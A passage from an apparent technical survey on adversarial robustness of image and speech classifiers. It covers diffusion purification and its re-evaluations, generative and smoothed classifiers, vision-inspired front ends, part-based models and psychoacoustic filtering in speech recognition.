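The theorem doesn't show how much noise is enough. At t* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, or 43 brightness steps. This is enough to hide a change of 8 steps in any single pixel value, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the evidence adds up across them as in the linear example. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value has length 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. Someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could tell from the noisy version whether the perturbation was there, with an error rate below one in a million.

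Reducing that gap to one standard deviation would take noise of 1.74 per value, more than the whole range from black to white. The same noise weakens the evidence for the true class. If two images from different classes differ by a length of 5, noise of 0.17 leaves them about 30 standard deviations apart, and noise of 1.74 leaves them about 3 apart. Noise shrinks the evidence from the perturbation and the evidence for the true class by the same factor, so noise alone can't separate them. The diffusion model has to do that by detecting that natural images don't contain the perturbation.

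When noise has hidden a detail, the diffusion model fills it in with something plausible, which may belong to another class. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, measured the effect on unattacked images. They added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, removed it with one step of a diffusion model and classified the results with a vision transformer whose accuracy is normally 97.9%. Accuracy fell to 85.5% at a noise level of 0.25, 72.3% at 0.5 and 44.8% at 1.0. DiffPure's noise level is 0.17 on the same scale. Removing the noise in many random steps gave sharper pictures, but they often showed something different from the original.

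Purification can harm a classifier that is already robust. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) placed purification before an adversarially trained network that had 69.03% accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy fell to 58.24% at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had reported that a similar combination improved robustness, but they used a weaker attack.

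### Why the robust accuracy fell

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step. The usual calculation stores the internal activations of all the steps, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation alongside the denoising equation to get the gradient and needs little memory. The result is exact in theory, but numerical errors accumulate in practice.

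Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. They computed the gradient through this substitute and tested the resulting images on the full defence. They also replaced AutoAttack with 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. Later researchers computed the exact gradient by gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the activations when the backward pass needs them. *ADBM* (2024) used this method, as did Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

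| Test | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Identity (BPDA) | PGD or AutoAttack | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | PGD | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | PGD | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, one purification | Exact | APGD | 45.69% |
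| Du and colleagues, average of 50 | Exact | APGD | 42.75% |

Better gradients account for most of the drop, since PGD with the adjoint method left accuracy at 74.38%. The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack was less effective than PGD, probably because its automatic step size depends on whether the loss is still rising, which is hard to judge when the loss varies randomly between runs.

BPDA, which had defeated JPEG compression and quilting, was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's identity approximation, which works for blurring and JPEG compression because they barely change a clean image. A diffusion model changes even clean images substantially, so the approximation points the attack in the wrong direction.

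A purifier called GDMP shows how misleading this can be. It guides each denoising step so that the result stays similar to the input, which preserves the content but also part of the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity, mean squared error and the structural index SSIM:

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD, shorter process |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
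| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions looked equally robust under BPDA, so anyone relying on that attack would have chosen SSIM for its clean accuracy and lost nearly all the robustness.

Testing these defences properly takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) spent about 2,000 GPU hours training a network to imitate a diffusion purifier so that its gradients could be used in an attack, but the attack failed. An attack on a weaker purifier with only nine steps worked, but took two days on two high-end graphics cards. Software errors can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *CLIPure* (2025), which purifies an image's internal representation instead of its pixels, reports that its code failed to carry gradients through the purification loop, and that the problem was first attributed to random sampling. The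 paper notes that Square Attack, which needs no gradients, could have exposed the error.

### How much of the robustness is luck

DiffPure is random, so the same attacked image may get the right label on one run and a wrong label on the next. Nie and colleagues found that a version with no randomness in the denoising steps had 39.86% robust accuracy, compared with 70.64% for the random one. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. Randomness could also have weakened the attack, and the later results suggest that this explains much of the difference.

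*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the effect of randomness from the removal of perturbations by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence will use. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mostly avoid attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations. No real attacker would have those numbers, so the test helps explain how the defence works but is not a fair measure of its robust accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a similar conclusion by mapping how purified images respond to small changes in the input. The purifiers rarely restored the clean image and more often smoothed the perturbation into one with a weaker effect.

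In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) also question the belief that a diffusion model returns attacked images to the distribution of natural images. They prove that a gradient attack on the whole defence mainly targets the diffusion model, causing it to produce images from the wrong distribution and add the misleading content itself.

They also object to tests that purify each attacked image only once. Suppose the defence labels an attacked image correctly 80% of the time. It will usually pass a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times will get at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The designer can respond by averaging many purifications, which makes the label nearly constant. In the tests by Du and colleagues, averaging 50 runs raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy by three percentage points, so some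 of the single-run successes were due to luck.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes broad, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks, rather than the ℓp norm of the change. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That figure isn't comparable with the ones at 8/255, but it undermines the claim that purification protects against every kind of attack.

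Purification still makes a standard classifier more robust. The classifier keeps more than 40% accuracy under attacks that use exact gradients, which reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Lee and Kim raised their own figure to 55.82% by purifying eight times with gradually increasing noise. But adversarially trained networks of the same size did better under the same attack, reaching up to 66.01%, and they classify each image in a single run.

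### Asking which class could have produced the image

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, which predates DiffPure, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons to doubt purification. Many attacked images already look like natural ones, so moving them towards natural images changes little, and the classifier that labels the result is as fragile as before. Schott and colleagues replaced that classifier with a generator for each class.

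Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), trains ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each includes a generator G_c, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image of digit c. To classify an image x, the method looks for the z that best reproduces it within each class. Up to a constant, the score for class c is

max_z [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ],

where σ is a fixed noise level and K(z) is a penalty for values of z that are unusual in training. This approximates log p(x | c), the log-probability of the image given the class. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule says to choose the class with the highest value.

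The squared distance in this formula limits the network's sensitivity. Let d_c be the distance from x to the nearest image that G_c can produce. A perturbation of length ε can change each d_c by at most ε, whatever the generator has learned. Leaving out the penalty, the label can't change as long as

ε < (d_wrong − d_right) / 2,

where d_wrong is the smallest distance for any wrong class. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.69. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the best z for every class, which they could check only approximately.

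They then ran a large set of attacks, many of which needed no gradients, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. One attack, specific to ABS, moved the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. The table also includes the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels.

| MNIST classifier | Clean | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
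| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Same, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS did far better than adversarial training under ℓ2 and ℓ0, although its training included no attacks. It did poorly under ℓ∞ because its score is based on Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 8.4, and the score offers no protection at that size. The rounded version of ABS did well under ℓ∞, but rounding alone had brought an ordinary network to 64%.

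The remaining errors also made more sense, because successful perturbations of ABS often made a digit look partly like another digit. Schott and colleagues also started from noise and searched for an image that each classifier would label a "one" with over 90% confidence. The image for ABS looked like a one, while those for the other networks were unrecognisable.

ABS didn't extend to photographs because its autoencoders could not model them well enough, and a preliminary version had only 54% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. ABS is also slow. For each of the ten digits, it compares the image with 8,000 generated candidates and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one, for a total of 80,000 comparisons and 500 steps per image. ABS also makes gradients hard to compute, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage in their tests.

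### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models represent photographs much better than those autoencoders did, and a designer can turn one that accepts a class label into a classifier. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) sets out the calculation. Add noise to the image x at level t to get x_t, tell the model that the image belongs to class y, and let it estimate the clean image, h(x_t, y). The score for the class is

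−average over t and noise of w_t · ‖h(x_t, y) − x‖²,

where w_t weights the noise levels. If the picture shows a cat, the label "cat" should help the model to restore it, and the label "truck" should not. Up to scaling and a constant, the score is a lower bound on log p(x | y), so Bayes' rule applies as before.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports that such a classifier, with no training against attacks, reaches 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under several adaptive attacks. This is about two points above the adversarially trained network that leads RobustBench. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) makes a similar claim for a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion, tested with AutoAttack and other methods.

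These claims need the kind of scrutiny that DiffPure received. The scores average over random noise and many runs of a large network, and under these conditions AutoAttack and approximate gradients overestimated DiffPure's robustness. RobustBench excludes classifiers with random components, so its leaderboard provides no independent check. The classifiers are also hard to use and test because they require so much computation. A classifier that tried 1,000 noise levels for each of ten classes would run the diffusion model 10,000 times per image, and 1,000 classes would take a million runs. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* introduces a modified network and faster sampling to reduce the computation.

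Modelling each class doesn't guarantee robustness, even when the model is exact. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, the exact probabilities p(x | y) are known. Bayes' rule combines all the weak features because each carries a little information about the class. The resulting generative classifier has over 99.9% clean accuracy but under 1% accuracy under attack. ABS was robust because it used a cruder model, with a small set of smooth images per class and a fixed allowance for Euclidean error, which gives faint cues little weight. A diffusion model that represents photographs more exactly could also learn their fragile features.

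### A denoiser with a guarantee

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model in a way that doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and needs a base classifier that is accurate on them. They built one from a public diffusion model and a public image classifier, without retraining either:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
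2. Find the point in the diffusion process with the same ratio of noise to image, which is where σ² = (1 − α)/α, and rescale the noisy image by √α to match.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate, repeat the procedure thousands of times and calculate the certified radius from the vote.

A single denoising step gives a blurry picture, but classifiers classified these pictures more accurately than the sharper ones from the usual random process, which adds fresh noise at every step and introduces false details. A deterministic process with many steps worked even better. At the highest noise level, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

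For ImageNet, the table compares their certified accuracy with the best earlier result at each ℓ2 radius:

| Radius | Best earlier result | Diffusion denoiser | Its clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

Some of the gain comes from better classifiers trained on more data than the earlier ones. But a WideResNet and a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 63.8% certified accuracy on that dataset at a radius of 0.5, after further training of the WideResNet on denoised images. LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. The denoiser loses its lead at large radii because they require heavy noise, which tends to make it invent content from another class.

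The guarantee still holds because the smoothing proof applies to any base classifier, which here includes the diffusion model. If the diffusion model hallucinates, the vote becomes closer and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid. Misleading gradients don't affect the certificate, because the proof doesn't rely on an attack. DiffPure's 70.64%, by contrast, was an upper bound from a weak attack, and a stronger attack could lower it.

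DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so a vote over many of its runs would also have a certified radius. With noise of standard deviation 0.17 and 99% of the votes for one label, the radius would be about 0.39 in ℓ2, or 1.8/255 in ℓ∞. The attacks that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 43% used perturbations with ℓ2 norms up to 1.74, well beyond that radius.

Even the better certificates cover only small changes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.33/255 on ImageNet. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which adapts the denoising to each image while keeping the proof, still says that smoothing protects only against small attacks and reduces accuracy on clean images.

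## Front ends modelled on human vision and classifiers built on object parts

People can usually still recognise what a photograph shows after an attack at the standard radii, although perturbations made for robust networks can sometimes sway their judgement. Many researchers have therefore argued that networks that process images more like people do should also resist these attacks.

This argument is weak because it doesn't identify which feature of human vision to copy. The eye sees sharply only near the point of gaze, and it moves constantly. Neurons in the visual cortex respond noisily to stripes of particular widths and angles. People may recognise objects by their parts, and they learn from years of continuous experience instead of labelled still pictures. Any of these features could explain human robustness, so a designer has to test each one separately.

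### A simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Networks that predicted the responses better also tended to be more accurate under very small attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

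Those three predicted the neurons better than any of the others, although their training used no neural data. Robustness may therefore make a network resemble V1, rather than the reverse. To test whether copying V1 helps, Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1:

1. Compare every part of the image with 512 Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade towards their edges. Their angles, stripe widths and sizes are random, but follow the distributions found in monkeys.
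2. For half the filters, set negative responses to zero, like the "simple cells" in V1. For the other half, which represent "complex cells", take the modulus of each pair of responses, as in the scattering transform.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every response, with a variance equal to the response, to imitate the variability of real neurons.

The model scales the average response to 0.324, the mean number of spikes from a V1 neuron in 25 milliseconds. The noise on an average response therefore has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. The later layers can still recognise the picture by combining thousands of noisy responses. They are trained on ImageNet in the standard way, with the noise switched on.

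The table compares three versions of a ResNet-50. The attack column shows the average accuracy over six PGD attacks, with two perturbation sizes in each of three norms. For VOneNet, the attacks averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each step.

| Network | Clean | Small attacks | Natural corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
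| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

VOneNet nearly equalled adversarial training under attack and lost much less clean accuracy. But the ℓ∞ attacks had radii of only 1/1020 and 1/255, or a quarter of a brightness step and one full step. VOneNet's accuracy was 61.9% at the smaller radius and 30.3% at the larger, where the standard network's was almost zero. The front end let the network withstand perturbations about four times as large as the standard network could, but at 4/255, the usual radius for ImageNet, VOneNet was close to chance as well. Averaging over larger attacks would have put adversarial training well ahead.

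Su and Kempe confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255, using a small convolutional network behind the V1 front end. Accuracy under PGD was 9.47%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 31.49% for adversarial training. The V1 model might be poorly suited to such small images, but the scattering networks with plain Gaussian noise did much better in the same tests.

### How much of the gain comes from noise

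Removing the noise lowered VOneNet's accuracy under the small attacks by 30.6 points, leaving it only about four points above the standard network. NeurIPS reviewers also credited the noise with the greatest benefit, and had some concerns about how the paper assessed robustness.

Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, but this produced less than half of VOneNet's total gain on attacks and corruptions. When they trained VOneNet with noise and then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test, more than half of the gain under attack remained. The attacker then has an exact gradient, so the remaining gain can't come from random gradients. Training with noise seems to make the later layers less sensitive to small changes.

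The biological details mattered much less. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions, instead of the distributions found in monkeys, changed accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, within the margin of error. Removing the noise eliminated most of the robustness but hardly affected how well the front end predicted the responses of V1 neurons. So a close match to V1, at least by this measure, doesn't make a network robust.

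Su and Kempe found that replacing the biological noise in the V1 front end with plain Gaussian noise reduced accuracy under PGD to almost zero. The plain noise was probably too weak relative to the V1 responses, because noise of 0.35 lowered the V1 network's clean accuracy by little more than one point, while the same amount lowered the scattering network's by 40 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the noise has to resemble neural noise.

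### Retinas and blurred surroundings

Later front ends copy earlier stages of vision. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) places a model of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, before the V1 stage. This model subtracts the image's mean brightness and divides by that mean, so doubling the brightness of the whole image does not change the result. It then compares each small spot with its surroundings, divides the result by a measure of local contrast, and adds noise.

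The full network, EVNet, outperformed a standard ResNet-50 by 9.3% on a score that averages accuracy under attacks, natural corruptions and changes of style, such as sketches and cartoons. When both networks also trained on heavily altered images, the front end still added 6.2%. These gains suggest the front end is useful, but the combined score doesn't measure how much robustness it adds at any one attack radius. The new steps mainly compensate for lighting and contrast, which an attacker doesn't need to change. Dividing by local contrast could magnify a perturbation in a smooth area such as a clear sky. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) studies another part of the retina, the electrical connections between neighbouring cells.

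*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) suggests that people are robust partly because they constantly see blurred images at the edges of their vision. Its transform, R-Blur, blurs an image and weakens its colours, with both effects growing stronger further from a chosen fixation point. Networks trained on these images were up to 25% more accurate on perturbed images than those trained on the originals.

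The blur itself is a weak defence. PGD can compute gradients through it, as through any Gaussian blur, with EOT added if the fixation point varies. The area around that point also stays sharp enough to preserve fine perturbations. Any lasting benefit would have to come from training, which might teach networks that often see degraded images to rely less on fine detail.

### The frequencies people use

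Blurring also changes which spatial frequencies a network can use. Psychologists measure the band that people use by adding noise at one range of frequencies at a time and recording how much recognition worsens. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) applied this test to people and to neural networks. People recognised objects using a band about one octave wide, with its highest frequency about twice its lowest. The networks used a much wider band, so noise that people could ignore still caused errors in the networks.

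Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, widened the network's band even further beyond the human one. Robustness therefore doesn't require a human-like band, though narrowing the network's band to match the human one might still make it more robust.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* tested this possibility directly, starting from "neurally guided" networks, which are also trained on brain recordings. One earlier network of this kind, described in *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), learned to classify ImageNet pictures and predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons at the same time. Neurally guided networks can be more robust, and they also rely more on the human frequency band and on very low frequencies, below about 3.5 cycles per image.

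In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), researchers trained other networks to favour these ranges without neural guidance. Favouring the human band made networks markedly less robust, while favouring very low frequencies helped modestly. Networks trained to favour both were still less robust than unmodified networks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the frequency band directly. It suggests that reliance on the human band is a by-product of whatever makes neurally guided networks robust. A network restricted to a narrow band may also depend more heavily on each frequency in it, and an attacker can concentrate the perturbation there.

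### Many resolutions and many layers

The most ambitious defence inspired by vision came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They argued that people never classify a single still frame. The eye makes tiny involuntary movements, and an object appears sharper or blurrier depending on where it falls on the retina. Their classifier imitates this and then combines predictions from many of its own layers:

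1. Shrink a CIFAR image to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarge each version back to full size. Add random noise, small shifts, and slight changes of contrast and colour, then stack the four versions as a single input.
2. Fine-tune a ResNet-152, already trained on ImageNet, to classify these stacks.
3. Train a separate linear classifier on the activations of each intermediate layer.
4. Combine the layers' scores using a rule called CrossMax.

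Step 3 relies on the observation that when an attack made the last layer of an ordinary network label a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still indicated a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected only layers at a similar depth. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once, provided no single layer could dominate the vote.

CrossMax is meant to stop one layer from dominating the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all the scores in that layer, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. It then takes a middling score for each class, such as the median or the third highest. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" scores of (4, 1), (3, 1) and, after an attack on the last layer, (0, 20). The averages are 2.3 for "cat" and 7.3 for "dog", so averaging gives the wrong label. After the first subtraction, the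 scores are (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so CrossMax chooses "cat".

An ensemble of three such networks had 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks had 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the ensemble's figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 tests used 128 images, so the standard error is about four points, which is far too small to explain such high scores.

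Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they changed images to raise the score of a chosen class, the changes often looked like that class to people. They proposed that a classifier whose adversarial perturbations usually make sense to people will also be robust.

### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in that defence. In one check, they replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failure on the real defence was weak evidence of robustness.

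The random changes to the input made the loss vary sharply between runs. CrossMax caused a further problem, because each class's final score depends on only a few of the layers' scores. The gradient ignores the other layers, even though a small change to the image can bring them into play. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their perturbations against a version that simply averages the layers, and then tested those perturbations on the real defence. They trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. Each PGD attack in the table adds to the one above it:

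| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made for the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first version of this re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but its code contained a mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that each round of the attack applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so a pixel value could move by as much as 160/255 over 20 rounds. With the correct limit, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20%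 on CIFAR-100, using a stronger model that combined all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. Fort and Zhang's team tested different models, but both measured much lower robust accuracy than the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. In a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network's wrong labels, seeing a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the new class.

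Recognisable perturbations are also poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net produced them too, although adaptive attacks had already defeated it. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments, even ordinary classifiers and CLIP produced recognisable pictures when the perturbation was built as a sum of patterns at several resolutions. This suggests that the multi-resolution representation can make perturbations look meaningful without making the classifier hard to fool.

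The defence kept some accuracy at a radius where a standard network usually has none, but its 10.9% on CIFAR-10 is far below what adversarial training achieves. Zhang and colleagues needed only known techniques to show the difference.

### Deciding from object parts

Part-based classifiers imitate how people might reason about an object rather than how the eye and brain process an image. A person can justify the label "car" by pointing to wheels, doors and a windscreen. If a classifier had to find these parts before choosing a label, adding faint texture to an image of a cat should not be enough to make it choose "car".

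*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes two classifiers that segment an object into parts before labelling it. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin and colleagues used a segmentation network to mark which pixels belong to each part, followed by a tiny classifier that chooses the label from the marked parts. ROCK, from *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022), also segments the parts first, then uses a "judgment block" that applies human knowledge of the objects to choose the class from those parts.

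Building a classifier on object parts doesn't guarantee robustness, because the part detectors are neural networks that an attacker can fool. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, so changing the wheels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the doors. Under an ℓ2 limit, changes to all the parts share a single allowance. If fooling each of three detectors takes a perturbation of length r on separate pixels, fooling all three takes √3·r, or about 1.7r. Real detectors also use the surrounding pixels, so one perturbation may affect several of them and reduce the defender's advantage under ℓ2.

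Recognising objects by their parts offers clearer protection when the attacker can overwrite only a small, visible patch, because the rest of the object remains intact. *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) tested part-based "compositional" networks against patch attacks. On a task with closely related classes, fine-tuning the parts raised one network's accuracy by nearly 15 points, to 75.9%. Adding the output of a standard classifier raised accuracy to 93% but made the network less robust. These results don't carry over to small perturbations, which can cover every part at once.

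A part-based classifier's robustness could also come from adversarial training or from the extra information in the part labels. Adversarial training can make the part detectors robust directly. It can also help indirectly, since networks adversarially trained on ImageNet can pass their robustness on to tasks that label every pixel, as *PartImageNet++ Dataset* notes. Part labels carry more information because an ordinary label gives one class for the whole image, whereas a part map for a 224 × 224 image labels 50,176 pixels. Learning to be robust seems to need more data than learning to be accurate, so these labels might help even if the classifier never used the parts to make its decision.

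Comparing three adversarially trained networks would separate these effects. The first would learn only class labels. The second would also learn to mark the parts, but would predict the class from its ordinary features. The third would predict the class from the parts alone. Any advantage of the second network over the first would come from the extra labels, and any advantage of the third over the second would come from the part structure. Repeating the comparison without adversarial training would show whether parts add any robustness by themselves.

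ROCK also has to be tested with an attack designed for it, because one of its steps is not differentiable. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* warns that this step may have made ROCK look more robust than it is. Both designs add many weights to the network, and their designers tested them only on small datasets of objects with clear parts, because few larger datasets have part labels.

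## Speech and radio signals: defences built on knowledge of the domain

Speech and radio signals are better understood than images. Researchers have measured which sounds people can hear, and engineers choose the form of a radio signal. A designer can use this knowledge to delete parts of the signal that carry no information for the task, or to force an attacker to make a change that someone would notice. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a cat, so designers of image defences have had to guess which parts of the signal matter.

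### Noise inside and outside the band

A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. In a simple example, this range is split into eight equal bands, and a signal has strength 3 in two of them and 0 in the rest. A classifier adds the strengths in all eight bands and detects a signal if the total is above zero. Without noise, the total is 6.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every band gives the total a standard deviation of √8, or 2.83, and the classifier misses the signal 1.7% of the time. A filter that deletes the six empty bands lowers the standard deviation to √2, or 1.41, and the classifier then misses about one signal in 90,000.

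The filter helps less against an attacker. Without the filter, the shortest successful perturbation lowers every band by 0.75 and has a Euclidean length of 2.12. The filter removes three quarters of that attack's effect, leaving a total of 4.5. But an attacker who knows about the filter can put the whole perturbation into the two useful bands, lowering each by 3, for a length of 4.24. The filter therefore doubles the length of the perturbation needed, and the attacker has to erase the signal, which a listener would notice.

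This result depends on two features of the example. First, the classifier gave weight to the empty bands. If training had already set those weights to zero, the filter would not have helped. Second, the task was only to detect a signal, whereas speech recognition requires telling similar sounds apart. If two words differ by only 0.2 in each useful band, an attacker can reach the midpoint between them by moving each band by 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.14 that the filter leaves unchanged.

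### Removing what people can't hear

Human speech lies mostly between about 300 and 5,000 Hz, but much of what a recording contains within that band is inaudible. Every frequency has a hearing threshold, the level below which people can't hear it in a quiet room. A loud tone raises the threshold for nearby frequencies, which is called frequency masking. It also hides quieter sounds of the same frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it ends and, to a lesser extent, just before it starts, which is called temporal masking. Music compression uses these effects to discard sounds that listeners won't hear, and attackers use them to hide perturbations.

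Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, tried to take this hiding place away. They accept that adversarial examples will exist and aim to make them audible. Their system modifies Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser:

1. Split the recording into short frames and calculate the strength of each frequency in each frame.
2. Use the hearing model from the MPEG-1 audio standard to calculate a threshold for each of these components.
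3. Set a component to zero if it is no more than Φ decibels above its threshold. Φ = 0 removes what the model counts as inaudible, and a larger Φ also removes faint audible sounds.
4. Delete frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.
5. Train the recogniser from scratch on recordings processed in this way.

They measured accuracy by word error rate, the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Unmodified Kaldi had a rate of 5.90% on sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. Limiting the frequencies alone lowered it to 5.55%. With both filters, the rate was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14. Each figure is the best of three training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

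Unmodified Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.74% on filtered recordings. The retrained system did almost as well on unfiltered recordings (6.33%) as on filtered ones. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that ordinary recognisers use inaudible information. Kaldi may also have made more errors simply because its training recordings contained no components set exactly to zero.

### Whether attacks become audible

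For their adaptive attack, Eisenhofer and colleagues computed gradients through both filters and tried four step sizes on each of 50 recordings. An attack succeeded only if the recogniser's output was exactly "send secret financial report". The table shows the number of recordings attacked successfully and their average signal-to-noise ratio, using the least noisy successful version of each. At 0 decibels the perturbation is as strong as the speech, and each drop of 10 decibels means ten times as much perturbation power.

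| System attacked | Successes, out of 50 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, perturbation not hidden | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
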